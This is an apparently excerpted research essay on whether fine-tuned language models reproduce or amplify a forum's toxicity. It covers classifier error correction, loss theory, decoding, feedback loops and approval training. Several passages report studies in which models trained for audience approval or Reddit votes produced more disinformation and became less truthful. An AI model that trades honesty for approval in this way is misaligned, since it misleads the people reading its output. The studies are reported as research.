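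Progress was also uneven across languages. In Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 77.1% of implicit hate. Forum jargon may cause similar errors, since little labelled training data covers it, but the study did not test that. The study also used the guard models outside their main purpose, which is to judge requests to chatbots, and its test cases were deliberately difficult. Error rates on ordinary forum posts could be much lower, so a researcher should measure them on the forum being studied rather than rely on benchmark figures.

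### What the errors do to an amplification ratio

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of toxic posts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate that a researcher observes:

observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. On a forum where 10% of posts are toxic, it correctly flags 8% of all posts and wrongly flags another 9%, so the observed rate is 17%. For a model that writes toxic posts 20% of the time, the observed rate is 24%. The model's true rate is twice the forum's, but its observed rate is only 1.4 times as high.

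False alarms cause this compression because they add a nearly constant amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The effect is worst for rare content. If 1% of a forum's posts call for violence and a model raises the share to 4%, a detector with the same error rates would report 10.7% and 12.8%, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 4. Misses distort the ratio less. A classifier with no false alarms would give the correct ratio even if it caught only half of the toxic posts, provided it also caught half of the toxic text from the model. A strict threshold therefore often gives a more accurate ratio than a lenient one, although it makes both rates look lower than they are.

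The analysis so far assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on forum posts and model outputs, but in practice it may not. A tuned model might use more conventional spelling and fewer in-jokes than forum members do, which would trigger fewer false positives. It could also use the forum's favourite rude words in harmless outputs, which would trigger more. The table shows the effect of changing the false-positive rate while keeping the true-positive rate at 0.8.

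| Text | True rate | False-positive rate | Observed rate | Apparent ratio to forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 10% | 0.10 | 17% | – |
| Model that doubles toxicity | 20% | 0.10 | 24% | 1.4 |
| Faithful model, plainer wording | 10% | 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.74 |
| Amplifying model, plainer wording | 16% | 0.05 | 17% | 1.0 |
| Faithful model, more rude slang | 10% | 0.15 | 21.5% | 1.3 |

A model exactly as toxic as its forum can appear milder or harsher than the members, and one that amplifies toxicity by 60% can appear to match them. Using the same classifier and threshold for both does not prevent this, and scoring more text only makes the biased estimate more precise.

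### Correcting the rates with hand labels

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the forum's posts and a random sample of the model's outputs. Comparing their labels with the classifier's gives separate error rates for the two kinds of text. A researcher can then rearrange the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

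For the forum, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 10%. For the faithful model with plainer wording, it gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, also 10%, so the false attenuation disappears.

A more direct method is to sample flagged and unflagged texts separately. In the example forum, labellers would find that about 47% of the flagged posts and about 2.4% of the unflagged ones are toxic. Weighting each rate by its group's share of posts gives 0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.4%, or 10% again. Checking only the flagged posts would miss a fifth of the toxic posts, including most of the coded hate.

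The labelling is manageable. With 400 flagged and 400 unflagged posts, the estimate for the forum would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Labelling 800 posts at random without the classifier would give a margin of about 2.1 points, so the classifier helps only modestly. The ratio is less certain than either rate. Even with 800 labels on each side, a faithful model's ratio could easily fall anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.2. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations wherever possible, or otherwise calibrated open classifiers that researchers publish with their results.

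Hand labels depend on the labellers' judgement, so labellers need to know the forum's slang. They should also come from more than one political camp, given how much raters' beliefs affect their ratings. Mixing forum posts with model outputs and hiding which is which helps keep labellers from judging a text more harshly because a machine wrote it.

Hiding the source does not fully solve the problem of reclaimed slurs, because labellers still have to assume that the author is either an insider or an outsider. A model belongs to no social group. If labellers treated the members as insiders and the model as an outsider, the same sentence could count as harmless in the archive and harmful in the output. With the judgements that Dorn and colleagues collected, a model that copied such posts word for word would then appear to amplify harm more than fivefold. The labelling instructions therefore have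 to set one assumption about the author for both sets of text.

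## Why next-token training should reproduce base rates, and where it falls short

In theory, a tuned model's amplification ratio should be close to 1, because the usual training objective is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. In practice, fine-tuning either stops before that point or continues until the model fits the training text too closely, and the resulting errors do not all push the ratio in the same direction.

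### The loss and its minimum

For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of 90% costs 0.105, and one with a probability of 10% costs 2.303 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The probability of a whole post is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss for the post is the sum of its tokens' losses. If p is the distribution of posts in the data and q is the model's distribution, the average loss per post is the cross-entropy:

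L(q) = average over posts x from p of [−log q(x)]

Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits it into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, the entropy H(p), is the average of −log p(x). It measures how unpredictable the posts are, and training cannot reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, the average of log p(x) − log q(x). It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss therefore reaches its minimum when the model gives every post its true probability. Such a model would also match the forum's rate of toxic posts, jokes or anything else, if the software samples from its probabilities instead of always picking the most likely token.

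If 10% of a forum's replies open with an insult, a model that assigns a 10% probability to an insulting opening has an expected loss on the choice between insulting and civil openings of −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or 0.325. A model that assigns a 30% probability has an expected loss of −0.1 ln 0.3 − 0.9 ln 0.7, or 0.441.

| Model's probability of an opening insult | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
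|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.441 | 0.116 |
| 10% (the true rate) | 0.325 | 0 |
| 3.3% | 0.371 | 0.046 |
| 0.1% | 0.692 | 0.367 |
| 0% | infinite | infinite |

A model can get this rate right without learning the forum perfectly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider multiplying the model's probability for a whole group of texts by some factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor is the group's share of the model's output minus its share of the data. They apply this to texts to which the model assigns high probability, but the algebra is the same for insulting replies. For the model that assigns insults 30%, the slope is 0.2, so making insults slightly rarer lowers the loss. The slope reaches zero only when the model's rate is 10%.

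The argument assumes that training can make one kind of post more or less common without disturbing the rest. It also covers only the overall rate, so a model could open 10% of its replies with insults but in the wrong threads. Some evidence suggests that the argument works in practice. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and became less so after reinforcement learning.

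### Why leaving something out costs more

The infinite loss in the last row of the table comes from the logarithm. If a model gives insults zero probability, a single insult in the data makes its loss infinite. Producing text that no member would write raises the loss far less. A model that puts 10% of its probability on such text, and otherwise copies the forum perfectly, has an excess loss of only 0.105 per post. A model can keep its loss low only by giving some probability to nearly everything people write, so *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) treats the loss as a measure of coverage.

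This keeps a kind of post from disappearing, but not from becoming somewhat rarer. In the insult example, cutting the rate to a third raises the loss less than tripling it does. For rare content, an error in either direction barely changes the loss. If calls for violence make up 0.2% of posts, halving their rate adds about 0.0004 nats of loss per post, and quadrupling it adds about 0.003. The ordinary words of a fifty-token post can easily contribute a hundred nats, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct such errors.

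A model can thus be close to the minimum loss and still have the wrong rates. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the toxic share of a model's posts and the share in the data to the square root of KL/2, where KL is the model's excess loss per post in nats. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a fifty-token post, which allows a difference of up to 50 percentage points. For the bound to guarantee a rate within one point, the excess for the whole post must be no more than 0.0002 nats. These are worst cases, and real errors may be far smaller.

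### Rare sentences and limited data

Almost every full sentence in a forum archive occurs only once. According to an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. Nearly every future sentence on the forum will therefore be new, and the model has to divide its probability among sentences it has never seen.

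Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check how well models reproduce it. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used artificial languages, for which they could calculate every sentence's exact probability. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as a language. Then they trained other models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 more.

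The models gave most of the new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error without eliminating it. Pretrained GPT-2 models showed the same pattern when the researchers fine-tuned them, which is closer to fine-tuning on a forum archive. When the researchers scrambled sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, the models gave the garbled versions too much probability. The missing probability did not go to the most common sentences.

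Any imperfect model will underestimate probabilities on average in this kind of test, because the average shortfall in log probability for sentences drawn from the true language is the KL divergence, which is always positive for such a model. The more informative results are that rare sentences were underestimated more severely and that garbled text was assigned too much probability.

This suggests that a community's rare voices would lose probability, but not to the majority. Suppose that 10% of posts come from members with an unusual way of writing, and that these posts lose 30% of their probability to garbled text while all others lose 10%. The unusual posts would then make up 7% of the output, or about 8% of its readable part. But a sentence can be rare because of its wording, even if the opinion it expresses is common. An extreme slogan that members repeat constantly is common wording,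 while a thoughtful objection in a member's own words may be unique. If LeBrun and colleagues' finding holds for forums, stock abuse should lose less probability than original writing, whether moderate or extreme.

Errors also build up as a text gets longer, because the model continues from its own slightly wrong output. Cao and colleagues gave base models of up to 72 billion parameters the openings of human-written texts and measured how uncertain the models were at each step as they continued them. Uncertainty kept rising in the models' own text, whereas the average loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly. On Wikipedia articles and r/WritingPrompts stories, this drift was about as fast in large models as in small ones. At the rate of improvement typical of the newer models on such text, cutting the error tenfold would take roughly 50 million times as much data. The drift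 makes text less coherent, though not necessarily more abusive, so there is better reason to expect faithful base rates in a short reply than in a long invented thread.

### What remains of the original model

Fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on ordinary web text. If fine-tuning is brief, much of the effect of that earlier training remains, and the model's rates may lie between those of ordinary web text and those of the forum.

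Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* how the influence of the starting point fades. They used low-rank adapters to tune four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. They calculated how often two independent answers from the model would agree and divided this by how often two people from the group agreed. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

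Before tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and tuning on a few examples hardly changed them. The fourth model's ratio started close to 1 and at first got worse, reaching 2.2 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. In a similar experiment with computer programs, two models started too varied and two not varied enough, and tuning moved all four towards the human level.

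A model can match the variety in people's answers without matching the answers themselves. For example, two random forum replies have an 82% chance of being the same kind whether 10% or 90% of replies open with an insult. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance for each question and group, which is the largest gap between model and people in the share of any set of answers. The median distance was between 32 and 76 percentage points before tuning, and between 6 and 11 points after tuning on all the data. Part of the remaining gap is noise, since some groups had as few as 60 respondents. This is fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model how common different views are, although choosing one answer from a list is much easier than writing a post.

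### Whether fine-tuning reduces variety

Other recent work seems to contradict these results. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tuned six models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, using ordinary cross-entropy loss. They had each model respond repeatedly to the same prompts and scored how much the wording of its responses overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short writing tasks, overlap for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 13 to 45. Variety fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons across two sets of prompts.

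They attribute the decline to models neglecting rare patterns in the tuning data and forgetting what they learned in pretraining. As evidence for the first cause, they report that focal loss, which gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly, brought the Mistral model's overlap back down to 29.

However, Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the tuned models with the untuned ones, not with the answers in Alpaca. An OpenAI model wrote those answers in a fairly uniform style, so a model that learned them faithfully would also become less varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared their models with the people whose answers they used for training, which is the comparison that matters for amplification. The two results are compatible. A forum's posts are probably much more varied than Alpaca's answers.

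Calibration is more likely to fail on prompts unlike the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can significantly worsen a model's calibration on exam questions in many languages. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain, reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. A model tuned on a forum may likewise give unreliable probabilities for questions that members never discussed, even if its probabilities are reasonable for the forum's usual topics.

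### Too many passes over the data

The argument for faithful rates applies to the loss on new posts from the forum, but training lowers the loss on the archived posts. These losses start to diverge when the model sees the same posts repeatedly. Because the KL divergence cannot be negative, no model's average loss on new posts can be below the entropy H(p). If the training loss falls below H(p), the model must have learned accidents of the sample. *Know Your Limits* (2025) states as a theorem that training a model's loss below the entropy of its dataset guarantees overfitting.

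In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted models by training them for 20 passes over just 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. On new text, the average probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave to its most likely next token rose from 48% to 74%. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 13 to 103. The model had become much more confident but much worse at predicting what people wrote. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) reproduced the effect with 260 passes over 2,000 samples.

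Readers might not notice the problem. When the software always picked the most likely token, human judges rated the overtrained Llama's longer texts at least as good as the human originals 43% of the time, up from 26% before this training. The texts were also less repetitive, and few copied long passages from the training data. A forum model could similarly write convincing posts even if its probabilities had little to do with how often members write such things.

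Once one token has most of the probability, random sampling usually picks that token, which favours whatever is already most common. Which token becomes likeliest depends partly on chance. When Carlsson and colleagues trained on the same passages in a different order, about 30% of the model's first choices changed. Two people who overtrain a model on the same archive could therefore get models that exaggerate different things. These experiments are much more extreme than normal forum tuning, such as the two passes in the 2023 study of several online communities.

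### Private training and rare patterns

Someone who fine-tunes a model on a forum may use differential privacy to protect the members' privacy. This method formally limits how much any single training example can influence the model. During training, each example produces a gradient, a set of proposed changes to the weights. Differentially private training caps the size of each gradient and adds random noise. Examples that the model predicts poorly tend to have larger gradients, so the cap removes more of what the model could have learned from them.

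In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it matching prompts about men and women and scored the toxicity of its output.

| Model | Average toxicity, prompts about men | Average toxicity, prompts about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
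| Before tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Private tuning, strongest of three settings | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Private tuning, weakest of three settings | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 |

Ordinary tuning moved the model towards Wikipedia's politeness for both sets of prompts. Private tuning mostly did not, and it made the text about women more toxic than before. Passages with many female words had larger gradients than passages with many male words, and private tuning widened that difference. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the model learned less from under-represented material, such as sentences that run against stereotypes. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences reduced the bias.

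The privately tuned models also predicted text worse in general, but this does not fully explain the bias, because models trained with the swapped sentences predicted about equally badly and were less biased. Oddly, the gap in the table is larger with weaker privacy. Across a wider range of settings and measures, the researchers saw a loose trend in the opposite direction, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The study also compares two sets of prompts with each other, not outputs with the corpus, so it does not measure amplification itself. Still, the mechanism would apply to a forum's dissenters as much as to its extremists, if both are rare and hard to predict.

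### The prediction for a lightly tuned base model

Suppose a base model is fine-tuned for one or two passes over a large forum archive, then generates short replies sampled from its full probability distribution, with no unlikely tokens cut off. For common properties, theory predicts that the ratio of the tuned model's rate to the forum's will be close to 1, with a small error toward the untuned model's rate. If the untuned model would write toxic replies 4% of the time and the forum's rate is 10%, the tuned model might reach 9%, a ratio of 0.9. On a forum politer than the untuned model, the ratio would be slightly above 1. More training data should bring both ratios closer to 1, though perhaps not smoothly, because one of the survey models got worse before it improved.

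The prediction that a fine-tuned model will reproduce base rates is weakest for the rarest content, because halving or quadrupling its rate barely changes the loss. The objective itself does not favour the higher rate. If the model produced a common kind of abuse at two or three times its rate in the archive on matched prompts, the more likely explanations would be a flaw in the measurement or heavy repetition in the archive.

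## How sampling settings and approval training narrow the output

The argument for faithful base rates assumes that software samples from the model's full probability distribution. In practice, people often use settings that favour likely tokens, because rare ones can derail a text. Approval training, which adjusts a model to write what people rate highly, can also narrow the range of output. It changes the model's weights, so adjusting the sampling settings may not undo the narrowing.

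### Temperature, top-p and beam search

Before each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. Software turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Any other value has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. As T approaches zero, the software comes closer to always picking the most likely token.

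Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws the next token from that group. Beam search extends several partial texts at once, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and returns the most probable finished text it has found, without any random draw.

Suppose a forum has three registers, which account for 60%, 30% and 10% of its posts, and the software chooses a register in a single step.

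| Setting | Commonest register | Second register | Rarest register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, abuse falls to about 2% of the output if it is the 10% register (an amplification ratio of about 0.2), but grows to 78% if it is the 60% register (a ratio of 1.3). Narrowing favours the most common register, which may not be the most extreme. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, and at 1.5 the rarest register would rise to about 16%.

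Real decoding chooses individual tokens rather than registers, which can reverse the result. Suppose that 60% of posts are advice and open with 60 different words at 1% each, while 30% are jokes and open with 30 other words at 1% each. The remaining 10% are abusive and all open with the same slogan. The slogan's first word has a probability of 10%, making it the likeliest token, so a temperature near zero would produce it every time. At a temperature of 0.5, its share would be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 90 × 0.0001), or 53%. Abuse would increase fivefold even though it is the rarest register, because its wording is the most uniform. Most forums probably fall between the two examples. An evaluator can check the effect of the intended settings by comparing posts generated with them to posts generated at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off.

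### When generated posts return to the archive

Decoding errors can accumulate if bots post a model's output on a forum and someone later trains a new model on the archive. Taori and Hashimoto analysed this kind of loop in 2022, using an example in which the most accurate classifier of nurses and doctors labels every woman a nurse. If users post their photographs with these labels, the next classifier is trained on data that contains too many nurses. A model that assigned the labels at random in the original proportions would leave the share of nurses unchanged.

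Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the rate in their training data to within some error δ, on average. This has to hold for any mixture of labels that the loop might produce, not just for the original data. If each round adds m human examples and k model-made ones, the model's rate can never drift from the original human rate by more than

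(m + k)/m × δ

The formula follows from the point at which the loop settles. If every model exceeds the rate in its training data by δ, the data's rate rises until the human examples pull it down as fast as the generated ones push it up. At that point, the data exceeds the human rate by δ × k/m, and the model adds its own δ, which gives the total in the formula. If four fifths of new posts come from a model with an error of one percentage point, the drift can reach five points, so a base rate of 10% could rise to 15% or fall to 5%. If half the posts are generated, the limit is two points.

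The proof assumes that calibration does not get worse as the dataset grows and that people keep producing the same kind of data. The second assumption is doubtful for a forum, where abusive bots might lead members to leave or become abusive themselves.

The first two experiments used images. In one, half of the images showed dogs, and the share that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels. In the other, the images showed activities in which about 70% of the people pictured were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as female, and that share rose to 97% after 16 rounds. It still reached 95% when humans supplied half of the new labels.

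The third experiment extended the GPT-2 test in which 23% of the web sentences but only 14.5% of the model's continuations were toxic. Taori and Hashimoto started with 20,000 examples and added 5,000 per round, 4,000 of them model-generated. With nucleus sampling at a top-p of 0.9, the toxic share of continuations was still 14.5% after 13 rounds. With beam search, it fell to 11.5%. Beam search also made the text more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks per output, which were common in repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling.

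Beam search therefore reduced toxicity, as expected for content that makes up a minority of the data. Both methods began at about 14.5%, so the difference came from the feedback rather than from a single use of beam search. The rise in quotation marks also exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers had estimated δ for that limit from the first model alone, and calibration was evidently worse than that estimate at some point in the loop.

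Overfitting the model with five times as many passes through the data stabilised beam search, which ended with 0.8 quotation marks per output instead of 5.7. An overfitted model's most likely continuation varies from prompt to prompt much as the training examples do, so always choosing it can resemble random sampling. Overfitting also made the model much worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599. These results come from a small, old model, but they show that a decoding method can lower toxicity while making the text less faithful in other ways.

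### How approval training narrows a model

Developers usually train assistants partly by reward maximisation. People rate or compare responses, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce responses with higher predicted scores. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with distribution matching, in which the developer specifies the whole distribution of text that the model should produce. A reward applies to one text at a time, so developers cannot use it to require, for example, that 10% of posts be abusive.

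If reward were all that mattered, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model trained this way to avoid toxicity could end up repeating a single meaningless but harmless sequence. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If a(x) is the original probability of text x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model has probabilities

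p(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes them sum to 1. This is known as a tilted distribution, because the reward tilts the original probabilities towards better-rated texts. Suppose that a model writes abuse 10% of the time and that abusive posts score two points lower than others. With β = 1, the odds of abuse shrink by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share falls to 1.5%. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.2%.

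The formula alone does not explain why approval training would reduce variety among equally good texts, because texts with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward text for being typical. From a public set of ratings, they took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

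Adding α log a(x) to the reward changes the best possible model to

p(x) ∝ a(x)^γ · exp(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r_true is the reward for actual quality. Among equally good responses, this works like a temperature of 1/γ applied to whole texts. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the effect is that of a temperature of 0.5. The measured values of α do not reveal how strong the effect is in any particular assistant, since that also depends on β. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, so part of the apparent taste for typical text may be a taste for better writing.

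The narrowing can be severe. According to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, a LessWrong post, the assistant Qwen3 answers Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks, the leading option scored over 14 points higher than the others. Even at a temperature of 2, a 14-point lead makes the leading option about 1,100 times as likely as the runner-up, so changing the temperature does not fix the narrowing.

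Approval training narrows output more on some tasks than on others. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which it reduced the variety of summaries but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to instructions. They also cite evidence that some models lose most of their variety earlier, when developers train them on example answers.

Approval training can both lower and raise the share of abuse in a forum model's output. Raters usually dislike abuse, which lowers its share. But they also prefer typical text, which favours stock phrases, and on some forums those phrases are abusive. If raters judged forum posts by how authentic they sounded, the second effect could outweigh the first.

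### Attempts to restore the range

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining corpus. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas. For a forum, the method could recover only the frequencies the model had already learned, which may not match the forum's.

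In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) retrained the models themselves. They first compared base models from three families with the corresponding assistants on seven datasets, most of which recorded the distribution of people's answers. The assistants' probabilities were further from the true distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons. On one set of opinion questions from around the world, the divergence for Google's Gemma 3 was 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the assistant, where zero is a perfect match.

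They compiled tasks from more than 40 data sources, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. They trained base models on some tasks and kept others, from separate sources, for testing. Each training example describes a source and lists several of its outputs in random order, and the loss counts only those outputs. The trained models matched the true distributions better than the base models in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The trained models also kept much of an assistant's ability to follow a description. When asked for 100 answers to a task with many valid ones, Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers after this training, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary assistant.

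Spectrum Tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary next-token training. Its success therefore supports the view that assistants lost variety because of what developers trained them to do, rather than because language models generally can't represent it. Starting from an assistant's weights instead of a base model's gave an equally good average match, but somewhat fewer distinct answers. A forum model built on an assistant may therefore recover much of the lost variety.

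Other researchers change the approval training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that keeps good but rare responses when selecting training examples.

### Upvotes and engagement as the reward

Forum members show approval through upvotes, which a developer could use as the reward. If abusive posts earned one point more than others, the tilted distribution would raise a 10% share of abuse to 23% with β = 1, to 45% with β = 0.5 and to 94% with β = 0.2. A modest advantage in votes could therefore greatly exaggerate the share of abuse if the penalty for moving away from the original model were weak. Whether extreme posts have that advantage depends on the community.

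El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two assistants, a Qwen model and a Llama model, to win over an audience. For the social media task, the models wrote posts about news articles, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities who chose between pairs of posts. The researchers then trained each model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The researchers ran similar experiments with election messages and sales pitches. GPT-4o checked outputs from before and after training for harmful content. The results below are for the second version.

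| Share of outputs with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
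| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The study's most striking result is that Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%, although its posts also became more popular with the simulated readers. The other eight comparisons all show increases, most of them below two percentage points. One post counted as disinformation gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, which is inaccurate but not extreme.

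The study is evidence that training a model to win approval can make it less honest. It is weaker evidence that such training makes a model more abusive, because El and Zou did not measure toxicity. They tested the results on real people only for sales, where participants chose the trained model's pitches 56.2% of the time.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used actual Reddit votes on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities to train a reward model. The model predicted whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to, and its predictions were right 71% of the time. Scott and Roberts then used these predictions as the reward for training six language models of various sizes. The language models practised on ordinary chatbot conversations in one version and on Reddit threads in the other.

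When the six models were trained on ordinary conversations, toxicity fell in five and barely changed in the sixth, so votes across Reddit as a whole do not seem to reward toxicity in general. When the models were trained on Reddit threads, toxicity rose in the two Falcon models and Llama but fell in the three Pythia models. The conversations used in training can thus matter as much as the reward.

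Truthfulness declined more consistently. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell in all six models after training on ordinary conversations. After training on Reddit threads, scores rose in the three Pythia models and fell in the other three, although the study's abstract describes the decline as consistent across all conditions.

Scott and Roberts removed explicit content and hid which subreddit each comment came from, so their reward reflects an average taste. A reward based on an extremist forum's votes could favor something quite different. When they added the subreddit and the time of posting to the reward model's input, it predicted votes better, but the smaller Falcon model's toxicity score rose to 0.100, compared with 0.058 before any training. A small Pythia model became less toxic under the same change, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict here too.

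Training on popular posts is a simpler way to use the same signal. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a model tuned on the most-liked comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for one tuned on random comments. Extremity alone had much less effect. A model tuned on extreme climate denial scored 2.37, compared with 1.91 for ordinary denial and 3.23 for comments that accepted climate change. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), the popular Twitter posts used for training were angrier and more toxic than the comparison set, and models trained on them scored higher on measures of psychopathy and narcissism.

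*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that toxic agents on a social network of AI agents drew slightly more engagement on average than other agents. This average can mislead, because 80% of the toxic agents drew slightly more engagement with their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% drew far more with their toxic ones. A reward based on engagement could teach a model to copy that 20%, even if toxicity did not increase engagement for most accounts.

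### Caricatures and flattened portraits

Many researchers skip fine-tuning and ask an assistant to speak as a member of a group. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tested this with 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models replied to the same tweets those users had replied to. The models received only a user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's names, biography and 30 past tweets in the other.

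About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. All six models produced few toxic replies when given only a user's political leaning. When they were given past tweets, toxicity rose, and Google's two models exceeded the human rate. The replies also became more partisan. When DeepSeek's model imitated politically neutral users, its share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

The exaggeration was clearest in political symbols. In the human tweets, 12.5% contained emojis and 3.7% contained hashtags, while both figures were above 49% for Mistral's model when it had past tweets to imitate. DeepSeek's model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. But a few hostile hashtags, including #kamalaistheproblem, were slightly rarer in the models' output than in the human tweets.

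Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets the model had seen. Replies from nearly all the models tended to fall in the more toxic half. This comparison is weaker than the one with the users' actual replies, because people may be ruder when answering a provocative political tweet than in their other posts. The human replies to the same tweets would need to be ranked the same way to show how much of the excess toxicity came from the models.

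The researchers suggest that training gives extra weight to slogans and other conspicuous tokens. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not do this, and the study did not test the explanation. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models to reply according to a profile and presented the past tweets as evidence of the user's personality and style. Following such instructions could lead a model to make the personality obvious, which a person replying on X has no reason to do.

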